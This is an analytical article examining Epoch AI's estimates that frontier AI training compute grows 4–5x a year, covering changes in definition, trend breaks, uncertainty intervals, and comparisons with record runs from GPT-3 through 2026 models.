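Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a numerical rule that would select the same ones. Under the rule they chose, a model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. The exact cut-off made little difference, since two lower ones gave similar growth rates of 2.0x and 2.2x. But the analysis used only 16 to 32 large-scale models over six years, and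 Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the slower growth might be noise and that they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

They also listed possible causes in case the slowdown was real: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. As a forecast, 2.3x a year would have been far too low. It implies about tenfold growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Epoch estimates that the actual increase was nearly 70-fold.

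### New data and a new definition in 2024

The May 2024 update only slightly changed the estimated growth rate for notable models as a whole. Using more than three times as many compute estimates as before, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). The earlier estimate of 4.4x is within that interval. Fitting only the models released since the 2022 paper also gave 4.4x, though with a very large margin of error.

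The rate for the largest models rose from 2.3x to 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x), and here Epoch had changed the definition. It replaced the cut-off by standard deviations with the top-ten ranking. Epoch preferred this rule because outliers and very small models affect it less. It also published what the old rule would have given with the new data, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

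| Definition of the largest models | Data and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 standard deviations above average | 2022 data, late 2015 to early 2022 | 2.3x (95%: 1.6x to 3.0x) |
| 0.76 standard deviations above average | 2024 data, 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x (90%: 3.4x to 4.0x) |
| Ten largest at release | 2024 data, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (90%: 4.9x to 5.7x) |

The step from 3.7x to 5.3x comes entirely from the change in definition, because the data and the period are the same. The two intervals don't overlap. The step from 2.3x to 3.7x reflects both new models and a start date more than five years earlier, so it doesn't show how much the new models alone changed the estimate.

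The top-ten rule probably gives a steeper line because it became stricter as the field grew. Epoch's current list of notable models has only ten entries for 2010 and 2011 combined, so a model did not have to be exceptional then to rank among the ten largest. By 2023, it had to be larger than hundreds of others. A line that starts with fairly ordinary models and ends with extreme ones rises faster than the training compute of a typical model. The old rule selected a more constant share of each period's models, roughly the top fifth if the logarithms of their training compute follow a bell curve.

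Using the top ten models rather than another number has little effect on the estimate. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, and the growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x. In a later analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI compared the top five, ten and fifteen and found no statistically significant differences. These checks test only the choice of cut-off, not whether growth was steady over the whole period.

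Language models needed separate treatment because they were small compared with the largest game-playing and image systems in 2017 and caught up around 2020. From June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer (the design behind modern language models), to May 2024, the compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year (7.4x to 12.2x). That rate is unlikely to continue because it includes the years of catching up. When Epoch fitted the ten largest language models and allowed the growth rate to change once, the rate changed in mid-2020 and was 5.0x a year afterward (3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch labels that interval 90% in one place and 80% in another.

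### The slowdown around 2018

A rate of 5.3x since 2010 would be a poor guide to the future if most of the fast growth came early in the period. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had argued in *Scaling AI* (December 2023) that it did. He used Epoch's data but kept only models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that starts steep and then bends to a flatter slope fitted these models far better than a straight one.

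A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight line, because it has more numbers to adjust. Lohn therefore compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines how badly a line misses the points with a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and the bent line scored 32 lower than the straight one. On the scale Lohn used, a difference below 2 is insignificant and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence.

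Lohn's rule gives some reason to discount that margin. It ties each model's inclusion to the previous record, so one outlier can affect the sample for years. If AlphaGo Zero held the record at around 2e23 FLOP, later models needed about 2e22 FLOP to be included. In Epoch's current list, the first to reach that level is Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, in September 2019. A gap of almost two years, followed by models that used no more compute than the old record, would produce a bend in the trend even if compute kept growing steadily in most of the field.

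Lohn also pointed to the growing gaps between OpenAI's GPT models: about 250 days between the first two, 500 before GPT-3 and 1,000 before GPT-4. Longer gaps could simply mean larger steps, but by Epoch's figures the yearly growth in training compute fell too, from about 50x between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to about 4.5x between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the rate that Epoch went on to project. Lohn read the bend as an early sign that diminishing returns were putting companies off ever-larger models. The data showed that growth was slower after the bend than before it, but not that it was still slowing.

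Epoch found the same bend using the top-ten definition. In May 2024, it compared a straight line, a line with a bend, two separate lines with a jump between them, and a curve that keeps accelerating. For frontier models, the bend and the jump both did better than the straight line in every bootstrap sample, with the break in 2018. The accelerating curve did worst.

The growth rate after the break depends on the shape, and also on whether the data include AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master. Epoch left these two out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games. Epoch AI gives all four combinations:

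| Shape of the trend | Growth after 2018, without the two AlphaGo models | Growth after 2018, with them |
|---|---|---|
| One bend | 4.17x (3.58x to 4.86x) | 3.33x (2.78x to 4.12x) |
| Two lines with a jump | 4.82x (3.80x to 5.99x) | 4.35x (3.71x to 5.34x) |

Epoch highlighted the figure in the top left cell, 4.2x a year with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. Including the AlphaGo models lowers it to 3.3x, well below the 4–5x range. They are only two of roughly a hundred models, but they are very large outliers from 2017, so they raise the point from which later growth starts.

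The 3.3x figure deserves less weight than Epoch gave it. In the article's main text, Epoch calls it the best fit when the AlphaGo models are included. But the version with a jump, which has growth of 4.35x, is better by about 6 on the BIC scores in the appendix. Without the AlphaGo models, the two shapes are nearly tied (a difference of 1.7), so the data barely distinguish between 4.2x and 4.8x. This is probably the best argument for quoting a range of 4–5x.

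A sudden rise or drop between trend lines can affect the overall growth rate, and this is hard to see from the rate alone. In the 2022 data, compute grew about 9.5x a year from AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition system, to the end of 2017, and about 6.3x a year from then to early 2022. Over the whole period it grew only 4.3x a year, less than in either part, because the second trend line starts well below the end of the first.

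Epoch's database may no longer have the AlphaGo problem. It now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20, whereas Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2e23 for AlphaGo Zero, some 300 times more. Leaving the simulated games out of the new figures would explain a drop of that size. At 6.5e20 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero would be smaller than a translation system that Google published a year earlier, and there would be no reason to exclude it from a new fit.

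Epoch suggested that developers could scale up quickly before 2018 because their experiments used much less hardware than they could have used. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build, so growth slowed. Epoch was not confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing better than the one suggested in 2022, a chip shortage that began two years after the slowdown.

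The trend for notable models as a whole has no clear break. A straight line had the best BIC score, and a line with a bend scored better in only 42% of the bootstrap samples. In the fits with a bend, the interval for recent growth ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. Some samples placed the bend as late as October 2023, so the slope after it depended on only the last few months of models.

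### From "4–5x" to "5x"

In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the growth of frontier training compute at 4–5x a year. Epoch's current headline figure is 5x. The two figures describe different sets of models, so the change is not simply a small upward revision.

By 2025, Epoch had begun to define the frontier as language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at release. Epoch's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives growth of 4.8x a year (4.1x to 5.6x), based on 42 such models. In 2026, Epoch put the rate at roughly 5x (4x to 6x), and its dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, still showed 5x.

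| Published | Models | Period of the fit | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All milestone models | 2010 to early 2022 | 4.4x | 3.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
| May 2024 | Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| May 2024 | Ten largest | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| May 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
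| 2025 | Notable | 2010 to 2025 | 4.4x or 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x (for 4.7x) |
| 2025 | Five largest language models | 2020 to 2025 | 4.8x | 4.1x to 5.6x |
| 2026 | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

The newest figures, 4.8x and 5x, show essentially no change from the 5.0x that Epoch found in 2024 for the ten largest language models since mid-2020, which is the fair comparison. The move from 4.2x to 5x came mainly from dropping other kinds of model and starting the trend line in 2020. The interval has narrowed partly because there are more models and partly because Epoch now fixes the start of the line at 2020, whereas in 2024 it had to estimate when the growth rate changed.

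Starting the trend line in January 2020 may make the growth rate slightly too high, because language models were still catching up for the first few months and low points at the beginning of a line make it steeper. By Epoch's current figures, Microsoft's Turing-NLG entered the top five in February 2020 with 1.6e22 FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-3 used three months later.

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grows 4.4x a year, and its detailed analysis gives the same headline rate. However, the regression results in that analysis, from 428 models, show 4.7x, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. (Epoch calculated this interval with a standard formula for the uncertainty of a slope, not with the bootstrap.) Perhaps Epoch updated one number but not the other. Both rates are a little above the 4.1x estimate from 2024. New models account for some of the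 increase, but Epoch's newer rule of including models because of their training cost also raises the rate.

### How much the latest figure says about 2026

The dashboard's November 2026 figure of 5x a year is weak evidence that growth continued through 2026. The dashboard also gives a figure of about 10,000-fold for growth in compute among the top five models since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. A line starting in January 2020 would reach 10,000-fold growth in autumn 2025 and about 60,000-fold by November 2026. The 5x and 10,000-fold figures are round, but they suggest that the line was fitted to little or no data from 2026.

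A shortage of data would explain this, because a trend line can't reflect models that are missing from the data it is fitted to. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems it examined. The 19 included every closed model from 2026 in its sample.

The top-five rule also makes the fit slow to reflect a stall in growth. A model too small for the top five never enters the data, so if companies released only such models, the slope would not change. The estimated rate would fall only once new models were large enough to enter the top five but still below the trend line.

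A trend line fitted only to models released after May 2024 is based on little data. Epoch's list, which runs to September 2025, contains nine language models released after May 2024 that ranked in the top five at release: Nemotron-4 340B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, GLM-4-Plus, Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4. A line through them rises about 15x a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 5x to 43x.

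That isn't a sign of explosive growth, because the line starts in a lull and so exaggerates the rate. Five of the nine models came out between June and August 2024, and all five were smaller than Gemini Ultra, from the previous December. Three of the other four are the very large runs of 2025, so the line mostly measures the step from one group to the other. It gives no evidence that growth fell below 4x a year before mid-2025, but nine models can't establish much more than that.

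### What the error bars cover

The intervals around these rates show how precisely the data determine the slope of the line. The range in which future models will fall, often confused with these intervals, is much wider because individual models scatter around any trend.

The line for the five largest language models fits well, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that it accounts for 91% of the variation in the data. If the 42 models are spread evenly over the period, a model typically differs from the line by a factor of 2.2. About 90% of new top-five models would then fall within a factor of 3.6 above or below the line, even if its slope were known exactly. For notable models, R² is only 0.60, and the errors that Epoch AI reported in 2024 correspond to a typical difference of a factor of about 60. That line describes the growth of the whole field but is almost no help in estimating the compute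 of any one model.

A record run usually lies above a trend line drawn through the middle of the group. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 against fitting trends to record runs, because a few unusually large projects would dominate them. When they fitted a trend to the record runs from 2015 to 2022, they found that compute grew about 2x a year with the two AlphaGo models included and about 3x without them.

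Even a narrow interval for the annual growth rate implies a wide range of compute after several years, because the difference compounds. The interval for frontier models after 2018 is 3.6x to 4.9x a year. Over five years, growth of 3.6x a year multiplies compute by about 600, while growth of 4.9x multiplies it by about 2,800, or 4.7 times as much. The newer interval is 4x to 6x a year, and growth at the upper end produces 7.6 times as much compute after five years as growth at the lower end.

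Over short periods the intervals become so wide that they are almost useless. The uncertainty of a slope is roughly

scatter around the line ÷ (√number of models × spread of their release dates)

so a short period hurts twice, by reducing both the number of models and the spread of dates. That is why the interval for notable models from February 2022 to May 2024 ran from 1.5x to 11.8x a year. Compute could have almost stagnated or grown as fast as Amodei and Hernandez found in 2018, and the data would not have ruled out either. Epoch described the central estimate of 4.4x as consistent with its earlier result, which is true, but so would have been almost anything else. The evidence that growth held up in those 27 months has to come mainly from the large models, which scatter less.

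The intervals are also too narrow because the bootstrap treats each model as separate evidence, even though some models share most of their training. Google's PaLM, Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are all versions of one model from 2022, and Epoch lists each at 2.5e24 to 2.7e24 FLOP because it counts the original pre-training every time. All four were large enough to be among the top five language models, so a single training run can enter the fit four times.

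Errors that many estimates share are another problem, because they don't average out. Epoch AI assumes its compute estimates are unbiased. If they were accurate in 2020 but had drifted to twice the true values by 2025, true growth of 4.2x a year would appear as 4.8x. The random factors in the 2022 bootstrap would not have revealed this, since they raise some estimates and lower others. The change from published parameter counts to guesses about chips and utilization could cause such a drift in either direction.

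Finally, the intervals assume that one growth rate applies throughout the period. The May 2024 article shows how badly this assumption can fail. Epoch refitted its lines using only models from 2010 to June 2020, as a forecaster might have done just after GPT-3 came out. In those fits, compute grew 6.9x a year for frontier models (interval 5.9x to 8.0x) and 3.2x a year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x).

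Both 2020 estimates would have misled a forecaster, in opposite directions. Training compute for the largest models then grew about 4x or 5x a year, below the entire first interval. Someone who projected 6.9x for four years would have overestimated the increase by a factor of 4 to 7. Growth among notable models sped up enough to raise the rate for the full period to 4.1x, above the entire second interval. The two methods gave very different estimates in 2020 but similar ones by 2024. Epoch treated this agreement as a reason for confidence in 4–5x. It supports the figure as a description of the years after 2018, but the 2020 intervals were about as narrow as those of 2024, and the rates still changed.

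## The projection against each record training run

The simplest way to check the 4–5x projection is to multiply one record run's compute by 4 or 5 for each year that passes and compare the result with the next record. Starting from GPT-3, every record from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025 falls inside the projected range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably used only a little over half the compute that 4x annual growth would have produced.

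### The record runs

| Record run | Released | Estimated FLOP | Expected from GPT-3 (4x to 5x) | Expected from Gemini Ultra (4x to 5x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 3e23 | starting point | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 11, 2021 | 8.6e23 | 2.0e24 to 2.7e24 | |
| PaLM | April 4, 2022 | 2.5e24 | 3.9e24 to 5.9e24 | |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1.4e25 to 2.7e25 | |
| Gemini Ultra | December 6, 2023 | 5.0e25 | 4.0e25 to 8.7e25 | starting point |
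| Grok-3 | February 17, 2025 | 3.5e26 to 4.6e26 | 2.1e26 to 6.0e26 | 2.6e26 to 3.5e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 5e26 | 3.6e26 to 1.1e27 | 4.5e26 to 6.5e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | just under 1e27 | 1.8e27 to 7.2e27 | 2.2e27 to 4.1e27 |

The compute figures are Epoch's, except the one for Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Its 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens give 8.6e23 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. Grok-3 has two figures because Epoch later lowered its first estimate. The table leaves out versions of PaLM that Google trained slightly further, because they used only a few percent more compute than the original.

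The range projected from a starting run widens by a factor of 1.25 each year, the ratio of 5 to 4. By September 2026, the top of the range that starts at GPT-3 is 4 times the bottom, so a run that falls inside it doesn't narrow down the growth rate much. The range that starts at Gemini Ultra is less than half as wide, so it is a stricter test, but it depends more on the estimate for a single model.

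### Epoch's own test, from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

Sevilla and Roldán made the first of these comparisons in their May 2024 article. Starting from GPT-3, they calculated that growth of 4x a year would lead to 1e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4e25 by Gemini Ultra's, while growth of 5x would lead to 3e25 and 8e25. Epoch AI's estimates were 2e25 for GPT-4 and 5e25 for Gemini Ultra, each within the projected range. With exact release dates, the 5x projection for Gemini Ultra is closer to 9e25, and the estimate still falls within the range.

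This comparison is a retrodiction, since GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra already existed when Epoch fitted the line. They were also the two largest models in its data and pulled the end of the line toward them, so a close match was to be expected.

A forecaster in June 2020 would not have known to use 4x or 5x. The two rates that Epoch found in the data from before GPT-3, 3.2x and 6.9x a year, give very different projections:

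| Run | At 3.2x a year | Estimated compute | At 6.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.7e24 | 2.1e25 | 6.6e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 1.8e25 | 5.0e25 | 2.7e26 |
| Grok 4 | 1.2e26 | 5e26 | 5.9e27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.4e26 | just under 1e27 | 5.4e28 |

Epoch described a projection of this kind as "reasonably consistent" with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Both do fall between the two projected values, but those values differ by a factor of 15 for Gemini Ultra and about 50 for Grok 4. Almost any outcome other than stagnation or explosive growth would have been consistent with the projection.

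The records between GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit the projection less well. Megatron-Turing NLG used 43% of the compute expected at 4x a year, and PaLM used 64%, though Epoch wrote that both lay close to the extrapolated line. Errors in the estimates can't explain much of the shortfalls, because the developers of GPT-3 and these two models published their parameter and token counts.

From GPT-3 to PaLM in April 2022, the record for training compute grew an average of 3.1x a year. GPT-4 came out 11 months later with 8.4 times PaLM's compute, which raised the average since GPT-3 to 4.6x a year. Before GPT-4, the record had been below the 4x line for almost three years. A single record below the line, such as GPT-6 Astra, is therefore not enough to show that the trend has ended.

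### The gap in 2024

When the article came out, the record was Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP, set in December 2023. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from that point would bring the record to between 2.2e26 and 2.8e26 FLOP by the end of 2024.

No known model released in 2024 came close to the projection. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the largest from that year are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP each, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus at 3.6e25 and Grok-2 at 3.0e25. All of them used less compute than Gemini Ultra, partly because developers were concentrating on models cheaper to run. Gemini Ultra kept the record for 439 days. At the end of 2024, the record was less than a quarter of the compute implied by growth of 4x a year.

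The gap may have been smaller than it looks. Epoch had no compute figure for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 or for the video generators Sora and Veo 2, although it thought each had probably passed 1e25 FLOP. The estimate for Gemini Ultra is also uncertain because it depends partly on benchmark scores. If Epoch overestimated that model by a factor of 2.2, the average error in its test of the benchmark method, the true figure was about 2.3e25. GPT-4o, at 3.8e25, would then have set a new record in May 2024, though with less than twice GPT-4's compute.

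### Grok-3 and Grok 4

Grok-3 ended the gap in February 2025 and was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch's original estimate of 4.6e26 was a third above the top of the range projected from Gemini Ultra and implied growth of 6.3x a year. The revised estimate of 3.5e26 was almost exactly on the 5x line. The reported 200 million GPU-hours imply a lower estimate of 2.8e26 at ordinary utilization, which still gives growth of 4.2x a year.

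Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. By then the expected range had risen to between 4.5e26 and 6.5e26, and Epoch AI's figure of about 5e26 is inside it. From Gemini Ultra to Grok 4, the record grew 4.3x a year. The results for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the best evidence for the projection, because neither model existed when Epoch estimated the rate and both were far larger than anything in its data.

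These two successful predictions are still weaker evidence than two would normally be. Both models came from xAI, and Epoch based its estimate for Grok 4 on Grok-3's training resources, so both estimates could be wrong for the same reason. If Grok 4's chips ran at 40% of their usual peak speed, its training compute was 3.5e26 FLOP, and growth since Gemini Ultra was only 3.4x a year. Measured from GPT-3, that lower estimate gives growth of 4.0x a year.

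The result also depends on xAI having competed. The next-largest run in early 2025 was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch later put at 2.1e26 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from Gemini Ultra would have reached 2.7e26 by the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Without xAI, the record would have grown 3.2x a year over those 15 months, short of the projected 4x but well within the error of the estimates.

An error in the starting value matters even more. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is right but Gemini Ultra's true compute was 2.2 times lower than Epoch estimated, compute grew 7.0x a year between the two models. If Gemini Ultra's compute was 2.2 times higher, the rate was 2.6x. The forward test up to July 2025 is good evidence against stagnation and decent evidence against a return to the two-year doubling time that Lyzhov found for 2018 to 2020, but it can't distinguish growth of 4x a year from 3x.

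### Where the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no figure for training compute, but OpenAI said the training run was its largest yet and used over 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. This agrees with Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

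The usual figure of almost 1e27 FLOP comes from Epoch by way of a newspaper graphic. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), a post on the Italian data blog Info Data, attributes it to a visualization that Aatish Bhatia made for the *New York Times* from Epoch's estimates. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) cites the same *Times* article for "nearly an octillion" (1e27) calculations.

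Both accounts also say that Astra took about 50 million times as much arithmetic as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Parekh gives GPT-1's total as 1.8e19 operations, which implies about 9e26 for Astra. Info Data says "over" 50 million, so the figure behind the graphic is probably between 9e26 and 1e27.

These reports all repeat one estimate, so they don't confirm each other. Epoch must have made it fairly recently, since its research summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The press accounts don't include the method Epoch used for Astra or how confident Epoch was.

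If the figure is right, Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4 after a gap of almost 14 months. Growth of 4x a year would have meant a fivefold increase over that time. The record grew 1.8x a year between the two models and 3.0x a year from Gemini Ultra to Astra.

Astra came about seven months after the 4x line from Gemini Ultra reached 1e27 FLOP, at the beginning of February 2026, and about five months after the line from GPT-3 did, in April. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, which might explain some of the delay.

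The slowdown still appears when models are dated by the end of training. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 8, 2022, seven months before its release. *GPT 6*, an unofficial summary on the site LifeArchitect, puts the end of Astra's pre-training around July 2026. OpenAI's training compute grew 2.7x a year between those dates, compared with 3.0x between the release dates.

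### Checking Astra against its hardware

The reported number of chips gives a rough check on Epoch's figure. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+" of a system called Grace Blackwell NVLink72. The article interprets this as 100,000 server racks, which would contain 7.2 million GPUs at 72 per rack. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter Stratechery that Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so Huang was almost certainly counting GPUs.

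A Blackwell GPU of this kind can do about 2.5e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5e15 in 8-bit. With 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak speed, the total depends on the length of the run and the precision:

| Length of run | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.2e26 | 1.0e27 |
| 90 days | 7.8e26 | 1.6e27 |
| 120 days | 1.0e27 | 2.1e27 |
| 180 days | 1.6e27 | 3.1e27 |

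Epoch's figure fits a run of about four months in 16-bit arithmetic or two months in 8-bit, both of which are believable. But LifeArchitect gives a start date of around January 2026, which would make pre-training about six months long. If OpenAI used all the chips throughout, the total would be 1.6e27 FLOP in 16-bit or 3.1e27 FLOP in 8-bit. The 8-bit total is well inside the range projected from Gemini Ultra.

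That is probably too high. The dates are unofficial, a company rarely has its whole cluster available from the first day, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. But "more than 100,000" is only a minimum. Epoch's figure is plausible given the hardware, though the true figure could be two or three times higher.

Astra would have needed 2.2e27 FLOP to reach the 4x line from Gemini Ultra, about 2.2 times the published figure. Errors of that size are common in compute estimates for closed models. Astra more likely than not fell short of the line, since the only direct estimate is below it, but the gap is small enough that one revision could erase it.

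华尔街见闻 repeated a social media claim that Astra has 10 trillion parameters, more than five times GPT-4's rumored total. The leak doesn't include the number of active parameters or training tokens, so it can't be used to estimate training compute.

Astra's exact figure will matter for forecasts that use 1e27 FLOP as a threshold, because at 9e26 it would not count. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach that threshold before June 2027. Growth of 4x a year from Grok 4 would have reached it in January 2026, so the question allowed almost a year and a half of delay.

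Josh You forecast that no new pre-training run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027. If Epoch's figure is right, that forecast has also held so far, because Astra's total, which includes reinforcement learning, is just below 1e27 FLOP. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the hundredfold increases between earlier GPT generations. OpenAI instead came close to that amount with GPT-6, 13 months after GPT-5.

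### Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5, Grok 5 and Gemini 4

Astra may not be the largest run of 2026. The most specific alternative is the guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which comes from the hardware that leading companies probably had in late 2025. It can be reproduced with four assumptions:

- a training cluster of 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips
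- a combined peak speed of 4e20 operations per second, in 8-bit arithmetic
- utilization of 40%
- a run of three months

Multiplying these inputs gives about 1.3e27 FLOP. They are reasonable, since each leading company is thought to have had 1 to 2 gigawatts of total computing capacity at the time. But the result is only an estimate of how much compute Anthropic could have used, and the company has not disclosed the actual amount. The same cluster would have performed only about 6e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

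If the guess is right, it could change the conclusion about the projection. When Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos in April 2026, a line growing 4x a year from Gemini Ultra had reached 1.3e27 FLOP, and one from GPT-3 had reached 1.0e27. A Mythos run of 1.3e27 FLOP would have matched the first line and exceeded the second, and the record would have kept growing at 4x a year for nearly two years after Epoch published its article.

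The same reasoning suggests, with less confidence, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have taken 1e27 FLOP or more. That is hard to reconcile with the press figure for Astra. OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest ever, so if GPT-5.5 took 1.3e27 FLOP, Astra took more than that and Epoch's estimate is too low. If Epoch is right about Astra, GPT-5.5 took less than 1e27. This conflict also casts some doubt on the guess for Mythos, which rests on the same hardware assumptions as the GPT-5.5 figure.

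There are only rumors about xAI's Grok 5. R&D World reported leaked specifications of 6 trillion parameters, about double the rumored size of Grok 4, and a cluster of more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. It also said the launch had slipped from the end of 2025 into 2026. If all the GPUs were Blackwell chips and ran for 90 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, they would do about 1.6e27 operations. With H100s, the total would be 6e26. Both calculations assume xAI used the entire cluster for one run.

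Google is even harder to assess. Epoch's mid-2025 list has no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and outside analysts don't seem to have published one for Gemini 4 either. Google owns enough chips to set a record without renting capacity from anyone whose statements might reveal the size of the run, so the lack of an estimate doesn't suggest that Gemini 4 was small.

OpenAI may also have a larger run. In August 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported leaks that a model code-named Doug would be the company's largest pre-training run yet, with a release expected by the end of the year. LifeArchitect uses the same name for GPT-6 Astra itself. At least one of these accounts is wrong, so the name isn't evidence that OpenAI has trained anything larger than Astra.

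### How much the starting run matters

The growth rate depends strongly on which two runs are compared. The table below shows the rate for each pair, based on the estimates above, with a range for Grok-3 because Epoch has published two figures for it.

| Starting run | Growth per year to Grok-3 | To Grok 4 | To GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.5x to 4.7x | 4.3x | 3.6x |
| PaLM | 5.6x to 6.1x | 5.1x | 3.9x |
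| GPT-4 | 4.3x to 4.9x | 3.9x | 3.0x |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0x to 6.3x | 4.3x | 3.0x |

Growth is fastest when measured from PaLM, because it was well below the trend, and slowest, or close to it, from GPT-4, because it came after a large jump. Starting from a record tends to make the next few years look slow, because developers set records by training unusually large models. GPT-3 was another such model, with almost 20 times the compute of Microsoft's Turing-NLG from three months earlier.

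The end date matters more than the starting point. With Grok 4 as the last run, three of the four starting points give growth above 4x a year, and the fourth gives 3.9x. With Astra as the last run, all four fall short of the projected 4x to 5x, with growth of 3.6x a year from GPT-3 and 3.0x from Gemini Ultra.

It is also reasonable to measure the projection from the date Epoch published the article. A reader planning for future models in late May 2024 might simply have taken the current record, 5e25 FLOP, and multiplied it by 4 or 5 for each year ahead. That gives between 1.2e27 and 1.9e27 FLOP by the time of Astra's release, so a figure of almost 1e27 is less than 20% below the range. This is a more lenient test because it leaves out the growth that should have happened in the nearly six months between Gemini Ultra and the article.

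Fitting a line through all the records makes the projection less dependent on any one starting point. Using the lower figure for Grok-3, the seven records from GPT-3 to Grok 4 give growth of 4.8x a year. Extending that line to September 2026 gives 3.3e27 FLOP, more than three times the figure for Astra. Given the scatter in the earlier records, 90% of new ones would be expected to fall between 1.1e27 and 1.0e28 FLOP, so Astra is just below the range.

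When Astra is included, the fitted rate falls to 4.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.5x to 5.1x. The projection still holds on this measure, but mainly because six of the eight records date from before or just after Gemini Ultra's release, or from xAI's jump in early 2025. Sevilla and colleagues' warning about fitting lines to record runs also applies here. Each record has to be larger than the last, so the points are not independent and the interval understates the true uncertainty.

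### Checking between records

The answer also depends on the day someone checks, because the record rises in steps while the projection rises continuously. Measured from Gemini Ultra at 4x a year:

| Date | Largest known run | Share of the expected compute |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 23% |
| February 17, 2025 | Grok-3 | 132% to 174% |
| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 | 110% |
| September 2, 2026 | Grok 4 | 22% |
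| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 45% |
| December 5, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 31% |

The two long gaps between records lasted 439 and 421 days, and by the end of each, the record had fallen to about a fifth of the projected compute (19% and 22%). Grok-3 ended the first gap within seven weeks of the end of 2024. It used 7 to 9 times as much compute as the previous record, enough to make up the whole shortfall. Astra ended the second gap but only doubled the record.

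By early December 2026, three years after Gemini Ultra, the 4x line projected from that model had reached 3.2e27 FLOP and the 5x line 6.3e27. Projected from GPT-3, the values were 2.5e27 and 1.1e28. A run of 2.5e27 FLOP would therefore have met the low end of the projection from GPT-3 but fallen short of the projection from Gemini Ultra.

### Undisclosed runs

Errors in compute estimates can make growth look too fast or too slow, but secrecy can only make the known record lower than the true one, because a company may have trained a larger model without revealing how much compute it used. Secrecy has become a bigger problem over time. The parameter and token counts of GPT-3 and PaLM were public, but the figures for 2026 come from one estimate that reached the press and several guesses about hardware.

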